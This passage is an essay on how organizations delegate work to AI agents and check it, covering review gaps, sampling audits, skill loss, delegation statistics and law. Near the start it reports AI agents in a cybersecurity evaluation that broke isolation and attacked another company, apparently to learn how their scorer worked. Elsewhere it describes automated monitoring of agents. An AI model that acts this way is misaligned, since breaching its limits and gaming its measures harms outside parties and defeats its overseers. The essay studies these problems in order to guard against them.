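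Giving an agent more access can make delegation better or worse, because it changes which decisions the agent faces. An agent working on an isolated copy of the payments service never has to decide whether to repeat a batch of failed charges, but one with access to the live service might. A company may have good reason to trust the same agent in the first setting but not in the second. The framework doesn't include a method for estimating an agent's goals, which is probably the hardest part.

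Restrictions are also useful only if the employer can enforce them, as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume. In July 2026, OpenAI meant to keep its AI agents isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation, but about 700 of some 1,200 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

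METR interpreted the agents' behavior as putting effort into the performance measure instead of the task. An ordinary employee might also try to find out how her boss judges her, but she has other reasons not to break into another company. A score that depends only on the result gives an AI agent no such reason, so the evaluation depended on the isolation working. One incident isn't enough to establish how often this will happen, and agents in a cybersecurity test are unusually well equipped to get past a barrier. But an instruction to stay within bounds is a weak substitute for measurement if the agent isn't rewarded for following it. The payments company would do better to give its agent only a copy of the service, with no connection to the live one, than to give it access to both and tell it to leave the live one alone.

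## Detecting damage to the work that nobody measures

After six months with an AI agent, the payments team might be completing twice as many repairs as before, with the same share passing the tests and no more complaints. These figures would look just as good if the code were becoming steadily harder to understand. The head of the team needs other evidence, and recent studies of software development suggest where to look.

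### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to each merge twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main version. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

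Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. AI probably accounts for only part of this rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer before and after adopting AI tools, and allowed for changes that affected the whole company, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell gradually from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly.

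A target like this gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, so the researchers also checked measures that had no target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The developers evidently produced more code, though these checks don't show how valuable it was.

Human review didn't keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1 times between early 2025 and April 2026. The share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number without a written human comment roughly quadrupled. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 61 had no such comment. By April 2026 there were 310, and about 245 had none.

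This doesn't establish that quality fell. AI reviewers may have caught the routine faults and left people with less to comment on, and an engineer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-authored work.

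But reversals and quick bug fixes reveal only faults that somebody notices soon. Engineers rarely reverse a change for being hard to read. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but say they can't rule out slower damage.

Human review also seems sparse in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests that AI agents had written for popular projects. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Some maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, may have read the code without recording a review or comment.

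### How a fault rate can fall while faults increase

A steady or falling rate of reversals is less reassuring when output is growing quickly. Suppose the payments team completes 100 repairs a month, and 6% of them cause a new fault exactly six months later. The monthly report shows six faults per 100 repairs. The AI agent then doubles repairs to 200 a month, and each new repair is twice as likely to cause a fault.

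For the next six months, only the six faults from older repairs appear each month, so the reported rate halves to three per 100 repairs although the true rate has doubled. In the seventh month, 24 faults appear and the reported rate jumps to 12 per 100.

The team can avoid this mistake by counting each fault against the month of the repair that caused it. It should also compare repairs over the same length of time, for example by the share that caused a fault within six months, because last month's repairs have had little time to go wrong.

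### Code written and software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares output at several stages of software development. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together raised commits (saved bundles of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases (published versions of a program) by 30%.

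The first and last figures cover slightly different tools. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the researchers estimated no effect on releases for them. Excluding those agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and publishing it, such as review. Some of the gap may have less worrying causes. The effect on releases built up gradually, so part of it may not have appeared yet. Developers may also put more changes into each release. AI agents tend to write wordy code, which inflates the early measures; interactive agents raised the number of lines changed by 741%.

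The gap is therefore weak evidence about quality. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet, and the data fit both explanations.

The payments company could make a similar comparison between the number of double-billing reports the agent closes and the number of customers who still get charged twice. If the first number doubles and the second stays the same, some of the repairs may be fixing faults that earlier repairs introduced, or the company may have more customers.

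### Passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer

Someone has to read the code to learn about the code itself. In METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs for 95 faults from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so the AI's results need adjusting for how strict or inconsistent reviewers are.

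After this adjustment, the share of AI repairs that maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the repairs that passed. This gap could be overstated, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests rejected, and OpenAI found that many of these tests reject correct solutions. But in a check on 27 faults, METR found only one where maintainers accepted a repair that had failed the tests.

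Only some of the rejections concern work that tests can't measure. Maintainers rejected some repairs because they were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, but others because they broke something else or didn't fix the fault. Better tests could have caught many of those failures. The mix of reasons also varied by model, with GPT-5 considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

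METR doesn't claim that AI agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have helped. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now about a year old. Newer models still have trouble satisfying maintainers, at least on harder tasks. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, scores code against merge criteria that more than 20 maintainers helped write. Claude Opus 4.8 scored roughly 50% on the benchmark's full set of 150 tasks, according to the software vendor Hyrax (2026).

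The gap may be wider for larger changes. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks, but none of the repairs that METR's staff read were ready to merge. The human solutions to those tasks averaged over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

Maintainers may approve a change that doesn't do what it promises. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) re-measured 30 merged AI-written changes that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the problem had been fixed. Some of those tests may have been meant only to confirm that the program still gave the right results. A test for an ordinary bug fix, though, should fail on the old code, so the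 payments team can run each new test there and ask for a better one if it passes.

### Losing the people who can check

All of this evidence depends on people who can recognize bad work. Catalini and colleagues predict that there will be fewer of them for two reasons. First, companies automate the routine work through which beginners become experts (the "Missing Junior Loop"). Second, experts turn their knowledge into data that trains their replacements (the "Codifier's Curse"). Each expert may gain from doing this, even though it reduces the future value of expertise.

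A company might not notice the first problem for years. Suppose it has ten engineers who can check the code that records payments. Two leave each year, and two juniors replace them after three years of training on routine repairs. If the company stops taking on juniors but lets the current ones finish, it will still have ten qualified engineers after three years, but only four after six. If it then starts training again, the first new engineers will qualify three years later. Counting the people in training would reveal the problem earlier than counting qualified engineers.

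Some experimental evidence suggests that people learn less when AI does the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomized study by Shen and Tamkin of developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average. The paper also cites a study in which people who relied on language models to write essays remembered less of what they had written.

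Both studies concern people learning or writing with AI, not experts losing skills they already had. There are signs that experts get less practice. One OpenAI researcher has said that he barely looks at raw code anymore. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, reports that METR tried to repeat its 2025 experiment on how AI affects experienced developers' speed but couldn't get reliable results, partly because developers were unwilling to work without AI. But people may refuse to give up a useful tool even if they still know how to work without it.

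Other findings point the other way. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI help than code written without it. In their own data, managers' code output rose the most after they adopted AI, by about 86%, so some people who had stopped programming may be getting practice again. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect simulated practice with AI to help people master skills faster. Experts who write down what they know may also make it easier for juniors to learn.

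So the prediction that beginners will learn less has some support, but it is too early to tell whether companies will run short of people who can check AI's work. If they do, the loss could compound, because in Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who is bad at finding errors does best for herself by not looking for them at all.

### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to find hidden damage is to have an expert read some of the finished work in full. She should choose it at random from everything the agent has done, including work that passed every check.

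If a share p of the repairs hides a defect, the chance that n reviews include at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 2%, 100 reviews include a defective repair with a probability of 87%, and 149 reviews with a probability of 95%. The reviewer must also recognize the defect when she sees it. If she does so only half the time, the effective p is 1%:

| Chance of recognizing a defect | Chance that 100 reviews find one | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
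|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 149 |
| 50% | 63% | 299 |
| 25% | 39% | 598 |
| 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

The company can estimate this skill by adding some repairs with known defects to the sample. If the engineer finds 10 of 20 planted defects, she recognizes about half. The planted defects should resemble the ones the company worries about, such as misleading names in the code that records payments. Otherwise, the result will be a poor estimate of how well she finds defects in her real work.

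A monthly sample of repairs is a good way to discover a kind of damage nobody had thought of but a poor way to track small changes, because measuring how common defects are takes far more reviews than finding one. If two of 100 reviews reveal a defect, the true rate could be between about 0.2% and 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4%, the company would need to review about 1,140 repairs before the change and as many after it.

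At an hour each, 149 reviews take one engineer almost four weeks. She can save time by concentrating on the riskiest repairs. Suppose a fifth of repairs involve payment records and 8% of those have a hidden defect, compared with 0.5% of the rest, which makes 2% overall. She then needs to review only 36 payment-record repairs for a 95% chance of finding a defect. She should still review a few of the others in case the company is wrong about which repairs are riskiest.

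### Following the same work for months

Even an expert can't always tell whether a repair will cause trouble by reading it. The team can check later how long the next repair in the same file takes, or whether the same fault returns. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to trace each defect back to the review the work received, and to record how serious the defect was and how long it took to discover. This would show whether lightly reviewed work causes more trouble later, although the comparison could be skewed because reviewers may have spent more time on difficult changes.

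A fair comparison requires giving the same later task on two versions of the code, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiment on maintenance. In one case, an AI agent's first change split a program's input incorrectly. On the next task, the agent reused its faulty code and failed, but it succeeded when it started from the original developers' version. Overall, agents did 5.6 percentage points worse when they started from their own code, and 14.0 points worse when their work also had to pass every earlier test.

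The payments team could run a small version of this experiment. An engineer makes her own version of ten of the agent's repairs on a separate copy of the service. Six months later, other engineers attempt the same new repairs on both copies, half of them starting with the agent's copy and half with hers. If the agent's copy takes much longer to work on, the team has found damage that its monthly report doesn't show. Ten repairs are enough to reveal a large slowdown, but too few to measure it precisely.

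### Keeping some measures out of the target

These measures stay useful only while neither people nor AI agents work towards them. If the head of the team starts paying bonuses for short repair times on old code, engineers will have reason to choose easy faults. If a developer trains a model on the reviewers' scores, the model may learn to produce what reviewers like to see. The inspectors in the Chinese factories avoided this problem by working in secret.

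Complete secrecy isn't practical for long, because the company has to act on what it finds. The people and agents doing the work will then learn something about what it checks. The company can still draw each sample after the work is finished and vary what the reviewer looks for. It can also tell engineers what kind of damage it found without turning the number of defects into a score.

### Working without the AI agent

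The team can also have its engineers do some repairs without the agent. This keeps them in practice and gives the company a current standard to compare the agent with. In the earlier break-even example, where a missed error did 200 in damage, an engineer's repair was worth 60 and a checked AI repair 79.8. Giving engineers one repair in twenty lowers the average value of a repair by only about 1.

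If she becomes slower at unaided repairs, either her skills or the code may have gotten worse. To find out which, the team can have her fix some faults in a copy of the service from before the agent arrived. If she is as quick as ever on the old copy, the newer code is probably the problem. If she has slowed down on both, she may be losing her skill, or she may have forgotten some of the old code.

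Bodkin and colleagues propose a less time-consuming test, the comprehension audit, for companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, and the people responsible for it explain its design and behaviour without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Between them, they must understand every important part. If they don't, work on it stops until they do, and repeated failures lead to stricter measures, such as withdrawing releases.

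The prospect of an audit might itself lead people to check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions put more effort into verifying them. But an engineer who expects to have to explain the code can memorize a summary the AI agent wrote for her. The auditors could make this less useful by giving her a small, unfamiliar fault in the same code and watching her look for the cause.

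## Which work organizations hand to AI and which they keep

If multitask theory applies to AI systems, we would expect organizations to let them work alone where results are easy to check and to keep people in charge of the rest. Evidence that supervision becomes lighter as checks improve, among tasks the AI does about equally well, would support this prediction. Evidence that AI systems act alone on work nobody can judge, or that people closely supervise work a test could check, would count against it.

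Figures on AI use don't test the prediction directly, because people can use AI without delegating decisions to it. A payments engineer who asks a model which database to choose still makes the decision herself, whereas an AI agent that issues refunds overnight has autonomy. "Autonomy" may mean that the agent chooses how to do the work, that it can act without permission, or that nobody checks the result. Companies publish a fair amount about how much their AI systems decide, but much less about who checks the results.

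### What people leave to Claude

Some of the most detailed data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which uses AI models to classify conversations with Claude. The figures are self-reported. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) rated how much each conversation left Claude to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5. Calculations, translations and answers to questions scored lowest, while apps, websites, games and presentations scored highest.

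The ranking is poor evidence about supervision in either direction, because the scale measures how many choices a request leaves open, not how easily someone can check the result. Calculations are among the easiest work to check, so their position seems to contradict the prediction, but they score low because they leave almost no choices open. A request for a game leaves hundreds, yet the person who asked for it can still judge much of the result by playing for five minutes.

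In Anthropic's chat app and its Cowork product, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt, even though blog posts are no easier to score in one product than in the other. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two thirds of the average difference came from people delegating the same tasks more fully. A difference remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used the same model. So the design of the product, or the kind of person who chooses it, affects delegation even when the task stays the same.

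The index also distinguishes automation, in which people hand over a task with little further input, from augmentation, in which they work on it with Claude. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that augmentation made up 52% of work on Claude's website, down from 57% a year earlier. Augmentation's share rose slightly in February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), so there is no steady move towards delegation. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate more. In an earlier edition of the index, nearly eight in ten of their interactions were automated, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*.

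### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

This fits the prediction, because tests can check much of the execution but can't show whether a feature was worth building. A simpler explanation also fits. The user is the principal, and whoever wants something done has to say what it is. Homeowners, for example, choose their own kitchens even when they trust the builder's taste.

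Differences between users are harder to explain this way. Anthropic had Claude rate how expert each user seemed at the task. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. In Catalini and colleagues' model, experience makes checking easier, so experts should delegate more, as they did here. However, the rating partly reflects how precisely people give instructions, and precise instructions may themselves let Claude take more actions. Experts also had more encouragement to delegate, because their sessions reached verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, about twice as often as novices' sessions.

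Over the same seven months, use spread to work that tests can't check. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together roughly doubled to about 20%. The study excludes sessions that run without a user taking part, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably the most autonomous.

### What AI companies delegate in their own work

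The share of code that AI writes is probably the best-known figure about work inside AI companies, but it measures how much they use AI. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's engineers direct and review this work, with help from an automated reviewer.

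Anthropic's self-reported results are strongest where a person has already set the goal and the scoring method. When the company asked Claude to speed up the training of a small model, the average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speedup. In another project, AI agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one, and closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential, compared with 23% for two human researchers. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals.

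OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. In September, the company announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) points out that the claim rests on OpenAI's own metrics. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system.

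OpenAI also reports that high-level planning accounts for a minimal share of the agents' output tokens. This is weak evidence that people do the planning, since a one-page plan can lead to a thousand pages of code. Intervention data are more useful. Over six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so people still had to steer work that was checkable to some extent. On these tasks, the limits of the agents' ability seem to have restricted their autonomy more than any difficulty in judging the result did.

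Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy without a person in the loop. In August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led or collaborated in more than 90% of the work, but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

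Automated systems do much of the monitoring of AI agents. Anthropic's most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at any one time, and an automated monitor checked every action before the agents took it. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or roughly one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Whoever assigned the work may also have checked the results, but people could have read only a tiny part of what the agents did.

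Changes in how easily work can be checked probably don't fully explain the increase from under 1% to 26%, because a quarter of Anthropic's research is unlikely to have become much easier to verify in six months. Better models and growing trust in them are a more likely explanation. Outsiders have few ways to find out. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that information about automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases.

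### AI on work that is hard to check

People also often use AI for work whose quality they can't easily judge. Guidance made up 11% of Claude conversations in the June edition of Anthropic's index, and more than 80% of those guidance conversations were personal. People used Claude more for emotional support, medical questions and investment advice at weekends. Someone who asks whether to leave her job may wait years to find out if the advice was good, and she will never see how the other choice would have turned out.

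She still makes the decision herself, so this is evidence of use without much autonomy. Companionship is a harder case for the prediction. A lonely person can tell at once whether a conversation comforts her, but not whether a year of such conversations will leave her with fewer friends. The AI system chooses every reply, usually with nobody else watching, even though no one measures the most important result.

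In hiring, a system can have a great deal of influence without making the final decision. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applications, and a manager interviews the top 50 and hires five. A person has approved every hire, but nobody has read the other 950 applications. The company will learn how the five perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed, so it can't easily tell whether the software overlooks good candidates.

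The evidence on management fits the prediction better. Managers made up 23% of respondents in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers may be using Claude mostly for other parts of their jobs. When asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned work that needs judgment and an understanding of context. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people. These opinions come from regular Claude users, and they reflect views about what AI can do as well as about what people can check.

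Businesses' AI agents often act without a visible check. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic looked at almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and about 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This would contradict the prediction only if complex work were always harder to check, and a compiler is quite testable. Approving every step also becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and Anthropic can't see any review that its customers carry out later. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where tests are common, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible.

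More large companies are scaling AI agents, but the share of companies reporting an effect on profit has stayed roughly flat, according to *The state of AI in 2026*, which the consulting firm McKinsey published in August. The cost of checking the agents' work could explain this, but so could the time it takes to reorganize work or a poor choice of projects. "Scaling" covers both agents that draft replies for an employee and agents that send replies themselves.

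### Competition, liability and law

Competition can push companies to grant AI autonomy before they can check its work, since unchecked deployment may benefit the company even when it harms others. Incidents push companies to limit that autonomy, but the work does not always go to people instead. In August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined the model to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that, in the training workloads it analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

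Liability gives companies a reason to check work that their customers can't judge. Catalini and colleagues expect some companies to sell guaranteed outcomes instead of software and take responsibility for errors. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the structure they recommend as a sandwich, in which people define the goal, machines do the work, and human experts certify the result.

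Suppose an AI agent gets 2% of the payments company's billing disputes wrong, and each error costs 500. The expected loss is 10 per dispute, and an insurer charges 12 to cover it. If checking each dispute costs 4 and reduces the error rate to 0.5%, the premium falls to 3. The company then pays 7 per dispute instead of 12, so it has a reason to check even if no customer would notice the difference.

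The insurer can set this price because wrong refunds are discovered within weeks and it can count them across thousands of disputes. It would struggle to insure against unreadable code, which may take years to cause a loss that nobody can trace to a particular repair. Insurance can help companies delegate work that is too expensive to check case by case, if someone can measure the errors in total.

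Lawmakers have mostly drawn the boundary based on how badly a decision could hurt someone. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, including those that employers use to hire, promote or dismiss workers. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone also requires a person to take part, however accurate the system is.

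Such rules limit what an AI system may decide more effectively than they limit its influence. A manager who has to confirm 60 recommended dismissals in an hour satisfies a requirement for a human decision, but with one minute for each, she can hardly investigate whether they are fair. For the law to improve the decisions, she also needs enough time, access to the evidence and the authority to disagree.

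### Other explanations of the pattern

In software, people may keep some tasks because AI does them badly, without considering whether the work is measurable. This explanation overlaps with the multitask theory, because developers train models on results they can score, which makes the models better at checkable work. But if ability is the main limit, people will hand over planning as models improve, even if planning remains hard to check, whereas the theory predicts that they will keep it as long as it is hard to check.

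There are early signs of this. Anthropic selected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had models suggest the next step from the same point. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Selecting moments when the researchers had done poorly favours the models, but the improvement between models is still informative.

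The ability of AI models doesn't fully explain how much work people hand to them. The longest Claude Code runs grew longer smoothly, without jumps when new models appeared. Anthropic concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. Users may have needed time to learn when to trust the agent, which is a kind of check on its average performance.

Regulation explains little about which coding work people keep, since no general rule requires a person to choose the features. It probably matters more in hiring and dismissal. Customers' preferences may also keep people in some jobs, and MIT Sloan expects "human-made" to become a selling point. But people who ask Claude for emotional support evidently don't insist on human company, even for something so personal. In Anthropic's survey, over half of respondents hoped to work with AI on things they found meaningful,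 and just over half hoped it would take over tedious work, which suggests that people divide the work by what they enjoy.

A company could run an experiment to separate the effect of checkability on delegation from the effect of the AI's ability. It could write thorough tests for a random half of the parts of its payments service and use the same AI agent on all of them. If engineers then approved fewer individual steps and read fewer repairs in the tested parts, the tests would be the likely reason. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage figures can't settle this, because the tasks people delegate differ in difficulty, risk and interest as well as in how easy they are to check.

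### Whether checkable work needs an autonomous agent

Good checks make it safer to let an AI agent act alone, but also less necessary. The payments company could use a tool that proposes a repair, shows the test results, and leaves an engineer to release it. If she can judge the repair in two minutes, letting the agent release it would save only those two minutes and any time the repair spends waiting for her.

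The agent needs some freedom to produce a good repair, because it has to run the tests, read the failures and try again, perhaps a hundred times. But it can do this on an isolated copy of the service and then return the result for inspection. The agents that translated Bun worked this way on a much larger scale, and Sumner still decided when to merge the code. OpenAI's model likewise produced mathematical manuscripts that people could examine before relying on them.

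Permission to act is worth more when waiting is expensive. Suppose a faulty release stops payments at night, costing 1,000 an hour, and an engineer takes half an hour to respond. An agent that can immediately restore the previous version saves 500. If it is right nine times out of ten and an unnecessary restoration costs 600, the permission is worth an average of 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 600 = 390 each time the agent uses it.

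For an ordinary repair, waiting until morning might cost 10 and the engineer's time another 5. If she would catch a fault that would cost 5,000 in one repair out of a hundred, requiring her approval prevents an average loss of 50 per repair. That is more than the 15 it costs, so the company should keep requiring it. Both tasks can be checked, but only the emergency justifies letting the agent act before she approves.

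An agent can also ask the user a question. Anthropic reports that 35% of the times Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to offer the user a choice between approaches. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Offering a choice could suit work such as reorganizing the payment records, where the engineer can't test whether a design is good but can compare two proposals before the agent builds one. This helps only if the agent recognizes which choices matter, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

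Approving each repair becomes less practical as output grows. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. An engineer with 100 repairs waiting may start to approve whatever passes the tests, and her approval then delays the repairs without adding any information. The company could release repairs to the text on the receipt page automatically and have her read a random sample. For the code that records payments, it would do better to limit repairs to the number she can read.
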